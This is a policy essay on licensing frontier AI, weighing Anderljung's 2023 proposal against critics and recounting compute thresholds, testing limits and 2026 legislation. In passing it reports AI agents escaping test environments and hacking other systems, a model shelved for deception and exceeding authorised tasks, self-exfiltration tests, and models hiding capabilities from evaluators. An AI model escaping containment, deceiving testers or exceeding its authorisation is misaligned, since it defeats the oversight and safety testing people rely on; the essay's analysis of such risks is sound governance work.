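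But Carpenter and Ezell, who thank Anderljung for his feedback, say that their analysis is not "an impossibility result". The United States introduced full approval for medicines in stages. A 1906 law let the government inspect drugs and remove them from the market. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and after 1962 companies also had to prove that their drugs worked. Lighter rules for AI might also teach regulators what to measure. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, though, that the worst harms could happen before anyone has learned enough to prevent them.

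Anderljung proposed handling the timing problem by making the requirements easy to update. A law can refer to technical standards that bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization revise regularly. Or it can specify the required result and let a regulator change the detailed requirements as knowledge improves.

This deals with outdated rules better than with missing tests. Anderljung told 80,000 Hours that a regulator in 2023 could only have instructed developers to think of dangerous things a model might do and try their best to find out whether it could do them. He worried that such a vague instruction would let companies get away with bad evaluations. If testers try hard to make a model do something and fail, that is some evidence that it can't, but another prompt might still work. A deceptive model might also hide what it can do.

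Anderljung said that if he could introduce the licensing regime that day, he would. But if he were guaranteed a choice between that day and a year later, he didn't know which he would pick: "Maybe I would say a year from now, but I'm not confident." He was conceding a good deal to critics who thought the tests weren't ready. Presumably he would still have acted at once because nobody could guarantee him the later date.

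The paper says that not knowing the best approach shouldn't delay action. Howard replied that perhaps it should, because a bad solution that makes money for someone can take society decades to undo. "We have time," he wrote, citing a forecast that gave transformative artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do almost all human work) less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043. His claim that there is time is now the weakest part of his case, because AI has advanced so quickly since then.

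Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who co-wrote the Carnegie paper, has argued for waiting to regulate, even though he does not assume that progress will be slow. In his interview on the same podcast, summarised in *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal* (80000_Hours, 2025), he thought that some form of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would very likely arrive within 20 years, and he took the risk of AI-assisted bioweapons seriously. But he thought that government in a democracy was "sort of meant to be reactive", and he feared that early rules would commit society to the wrong tools or to solving the wrong problem.

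Waiting is reasonable if the first serious harm is small enough to learn from. The harm might be too large for that in Anderljung's examples, such as a model that helps someone start a pandemic.

### Models or companies

Ball and his co-author, Ketan Ramakrishnan, also think laws aimed at individual models regulate the wrong thing. They would use entity-based regulation, which applies to a company and its practices. Their example is a law covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI.

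Ball and Ramakrishnan direct much of their criticism at compute thresholds like the paper's 10^26 FLOP. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers and performs better when given more compute to do so. A threshold for training compute doesn't count this extra compute. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics but almost certainly used too little training compute to reach the threshold.

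It is also hard to define what counts as training. Developers restart failed runs, try techniques that don't work, and use models to generate training data. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to count the compute for each of these, and companies could arrange their work to stay just under the limit. Lawmakers could base the rule on dangerous abilities instead of compute, but then developers would have a reason not to look for them.

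Some risks don't come from any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Many small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. By contrast, a drugmaker's actions don't usually make a medicine more dangerous after it ships.

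Anderljung had already accepted part of this in 2023. He thought a developer licence, which would apply to the company, might be more useful than separate permission for each training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't say how strict the rules for large developers should be, so a government could combine their spending threshold with his developer licence.

He had only a partial answer to the problem with compute. He told 80,000 Hours that regulators could also use a model's data and algorithms to predict whether it would be at the frontier. This might catch a model like o1-mini, but it would lose much of the simplicity that made compute an attractive test.

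The remaining difference is that Anderljung also wanted a regulator to approve each frontier model before release. Rules for companies could include this step, but they don't have to. A spending threshold of $1 billion a year also wouldn't cover a developer that found a way to build a dangerous model for $900 million.

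## What has happened since 2023 on the points in dispute

### Finding unlicensed training

Licensing works only if a regulator can tell which models need a licence and notice when somebody trains one without it. Anderljung told 80,000 Hours that licensed companies would be easier to monitor, because there were few of them and they would probably want to obey the law. He also suggested several ways to detect unlicensed training by anyone else.

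Besides having cloud companies check their largest customers, Anderljung would ask businesses to report which models they used, which might reveal models made by unlicensed developers. He also suggested putting an identifying mark in each licensed model. A developer could repeat an odd sentence, such as "Markus Anderljung is a leprechaun from Wales", many times in the training data. An inspector could then give a model the first few words and see whether it finished the sentence. This works only if the inspector can prompt the model, and a stolen copy of a licensed model would pass.

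Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of the 2023 paper, has worked out a stronger version of the business reports. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield 2026) describes a plan in which developers would register their most advanced models and confidentially tell the government how they trained and tested them, but wouldn't have to meet any safety standard. Commercial buyers would face penalties for not checking a model's registration, much as employers do for not checking that a new employee may work in the country. The government could stop people using a dangerous model by suspending its registration.

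A buyer's check can't catch someone who trains a model secretly and keeps it for private use. Howard objected that people could spread a training run over many computers, and then no single cloud company might see enough activity to ask questions. Toner and Fist, who summarised expert workshops held in 2023, thought strict rules might encourage this. They compared such rules with an American one that makes banks report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to split large payments into smaller ones. They recommended light requirements for cloud companies, so that developers would have less reason to avoid them.

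The physicist Steven Koonin is more pessimistic. In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), he points out that nuclear inspectors can visit enrichment plants and count materials, whereas someone training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented computers looks like someone forecasting the weather. But his example is much smaller than the training runs Anderljung wanted to license. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so a model of that size would need about 240 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. Meta used about 15 trillion for its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 2024.

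Very large training runs are harder to hide, but there are many computers to watch. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had under 4 million of the world's roughly 16 million working AI chips at the end of 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents. Google and Meta held a good part of the rest. Cloud companies' checks would therefore have to cover far more than a few famous AI companies, and would be much less useful if dangerous models no longer needed very large runs.

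### The record of the compute threshold

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. A law that used only the 2023 paper's example threshold would have missed these models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though he thinks compute may still be the most important resource for AI research.

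Even well-informed people had assumed much higher figures. Four days before the disclosure, the former Trump administration adviser David Sacks put leading frontier models at roughly 10^27 FLOPs, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). That may be right for the largest models, but it is at least ten times too high for most of Anthropic's models.

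Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that relying only on a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs of training compute had already left a serious incident outside regulation, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site IT之家. He was referring to an OpenAI model that had escaped its guardrails and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Since June 2026 Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10^25. McCandlish expected this to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he thought it trained its models more efficiently. Sacks objected that the lower threshold would impose costs on smaller developers and give richer ones an advantage.

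Lowering the threshold once wouldn't solve the problem for long. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that rate holds, the compute needed to match a model that once took 10^26 operations falls after three years to:

10^26 ÷ 6^3 = 10^26 ÷ 216 ≈ 4.6 × 10^23

The 2023 paper estimated that the compute for a 10^26-operation run would cost around $100 million or more. A run 216 times smaller would cost a little under $500,000 at the same price per operation. A tenfold cut in the threshold offsets only about 15 months of progress at this rate. The paper suggested that a formula might lower the threshold over time, but a formula that kept up with this progress would soon cover the small companies and academics that the proposal was meant to spare.

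This calculation overstates what an outsider could do, because leading companies keep many of their methods secret. It also doesn't show how much compute the most dangerous abilities need. backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute, in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov, another user, replied that the largest Claude models might still have used more than 10^26 operations. He guessed that even with training methods three times as efficient, a developer would need about that much compute to match Fable 5, one of the strongest Claude models.

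If he is right, Anderljung's broader claim could still hold. Anderljung expected the most capable models to be among those that used the most compute, but he did not claim that a fixed compute threshold would keep identifying them. However, Caputo (2025) had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws assumed capability came from larger initial training runs, while companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use to improve their models.

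Some researchers now suggest measuring progress by loss. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies set limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. This resembles Anderljung's idea of tying each increase in compute to the last model shown to be safe, except that it would be voluntary. Kaplan notes that loss is also an incomplete measure, because it covers the initial training on text but not the later reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems.

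Anderljung's guess about open-weight models has proved less accurate. He put them about two years behind the most capable systems and thought the gap might grow a little. By late 2026 the best open-weight models, which were Chinese, were some months behind the strongest public models and further behind the models that leading companies had not released.

Anderljung answered doubts about enforcement by saying that licensing would buy time for defences to catch up. A gap of months leaves much less time for that than a gap of two years. An American licence also couldn't directly stop a Chinese company from publishing its model in China. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz describes a possible American ban on Chinese open models, which the White House regarded as a security risk. Such a ban could keep the models out of American businesses but would do little to stop someone who had already downloaded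 one.

### What tests can show

Anderljung expected testing to remain uncertain even if a regulator identified every developer. One of his examples was ARC Evals, which tested whether models could copy themselves to another computer. Testers told the model which server held its parameters, gave it the goal of escaping and asked for a plan. A person then worked through the plan with the model, partly to make sure it did nothing harmful. A failed attempt couldn't rule out the ability, though Anderljung hoped researchers would eventually find something closer to proof.

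To catch a deceptive model, he suggested setting traps, such as a fake button that appears to let the model copy itself. A model trying to escape might press it. When Rodriguez said that outsmarting models would get harder as they improved, he agreed that this worried him. He wanted to combine such tests with safer training methods and research into what happens inside a model.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 is some evidence that tests can find problems before release. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble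 staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Critics of licensing had doubted that anyone could yet write useful tests, but in this case tests stopped a major product. The model's faults were visible, though, and the case doesn't show how many faults the tests would have found in a model that was better at hiding them. OpenAI also set the standard and made the decision itself, and a company under more commercial pressure might have decided differently.

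Testing can be dangerous too. Anderljung thought that testers could often leave out the harmful last step, for example by attaching a harmless file to a fake phishing email. But in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems, as Reuters noted in a December story about a Bloomberg report. This supports his view that permission to release a model isn't enough, since a regulator that first looked at a model shortly before release would be too late to prevent an accident during development.

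### Examiners inside the company

Anderljung described regulators' employees who sit in on meetings at large banks, and he thought something similar might help with AI. Anthropic has since adopted a voluntary version. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its internal risk teams'. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced that six people from METR, the nonprofit that grew out of ARC Evals, had employee-like access, and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

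Redactions limited the evidence in an early report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed this and listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Even people who had seen the redacted material thought that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

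METR can review Anthropic because the company agreed to it, whereas a bank examiner works for a government that can punish the bank. Outsiders can't check most of the key evidence. Under Anderljung's plan, a regulator could read the confidential material without making it public. Government examiners would be just as unsure what it meant, but the company couldn't decide how much of it they could use.

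### The laws governments adopted

The 2023 paper proposed safety standards, ways for governments to see what developers were doing, and ways to make companies comply. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 mainly addressed government visibility. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as the paper's example. As Koonin recounts, President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. In June 2026 Trump issued another order, which set up a voluntary system for companies to share models with federal evaluators. That order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance before release.

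Several other measures have gone further:

- The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Next Web, in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026), explains that it can evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
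- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. The Paypers compares it with New York's law in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million. New York has already opened registration for them.
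- Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to have independent audits every year from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).
- Six companies have promised the White House that they will form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The promise carries out a voluntary accord from September.

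None of these measures requires a company to get government approval before releasing a frontier model. The state laws mostly give governments and the public more information, and Illinois adds outside scrutiny. The Commission's powers come closest to the supervisory authority in the 2023 paper, since it can keep a model off the market.

The proposed federal FRONTIER Act might go further. As Mowshowitz outlines it, the bill would make much of the California and New York approach national law and add an emergency power to shut models down. He also mentions a "full licensing scheme" for companies with very large revenues and AI spending. But he had not yet studied the bill in detail, and it isn't clear whether the scheme would require approval before each release.

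The bill would also put enforcement under a single official in the Commerce Department and permanently override state laws. If that official chose not to act, no state could step in. Anderljung had suggested spreading enforcement across several agencies, partly to make regulatory capture harder.

Anthropic has also proposed letting the government block models. In October 2026, Politico obtained a confidential draft of the company's federal bill. Under the draft, the government could block only models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). Safety advocates said this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise the draft (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

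Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put the company's earlier proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company would eventually like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought this reply missed the main problem with the bill. The draft is quite far from the licences Anderljung wanted, and it gives critics who worry about regulatory capture an example of a company drafting rules for itself.

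An American president probably couldn't introduce licensing alone. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that a new law would be needed, because courts expect Congress to authorise decisions of such importance. They think a requirement for approval before release could survive a free-speech challenge if companies had fair procedures for contesting a refusal. They worry more that the usual process for writing agency rules may be too slow for AI.

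The US has no licensing law, but Mowshowitz mentions that the government used export controls to shut down Fable 5 temporarily. Export controls used this way stop a model after its release, and they give developers less guidance in advance than a licensing system with published requirements would.

### Whether one country's rules spread

Anderljung thought that rules in one large market could matter elsewhere. His example was the "California effect". When California set strict limits on car emissions, carmakers found it easier to build cleaner cars for the whole United States than to run two production lines. AI models are expensive to train, so a company might likewise make one model that meets the strictest rules and sell it everywhere.

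Anderljung expected companies to apply some requirements of the EU's AI Act outside the EU too. This is more likely if complying would require a new training run. If a company can adapt a finished model instead, it may do so only where the law demands it. For example, it could collect tens or hundreds of thousands of examples that reflect one country's values, train the model further on them, and keep the original model for customers elsewhere.

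For the same reason, he would regulate access to the market rather than where models are trained. A developer can move a training run to another country quite easily, because training doesn't need to happen near customers, but it would find it much harder to give up customers in the United States or Europe.

Legislatures show some sign of influencing one another. New York and Illinois have passed laws that resemble California's, and the FRONTIER Act builds on the state laws. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) says that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and around the world. But lawmakers copying a rule isn't evidence for the mechanism Anderljung described, in which companies apply one place's rules everywhere for their own convenience.

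The EU will provide a better test, though the Commission has had its main powers over general-purpose models only since August 2026. After the incidents with escaped agents, it reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), some lawyers think a research exemption puts this testing outside the law. If they are right, the EU can set conditions for selling a model but has less control over what a company does with it beforehand. That is a weakness of regulating market access, since leading companies now keep some of their strongest models for internal use.

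Koonin doubts that domestic rules can constrain developers at all. Banks can't easily escape their supervisors because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. But an AI company that found supervision intolerable "could relocate, distribute, or open-source", he writes. He also expects democratic countries to obey an international agreement more faithfully than authoritarian ones, which would put democracies at a disadvantage.

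He gives no example of an AI company that has moved to avoid regulation, and moving wouldn't help a company that still wanted American or European customers. Publishing a model's parameters is a more serious way to avoid regulation, because people can then run the model without buying anything from the developer. Hadfield's buyer checks could discourage businesses, but not criminals, from using an unregistered model of this kind.

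Koonin would require AI companies operating in the United States to document their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to show these records confidentially to a government body. He also sees merit in something like bank examiners. This would let regulators see much of what Anderljung wanted them to see, but Koonin opposes requiring approval before release because he thinks it implies a power to stop AI that no single country has.
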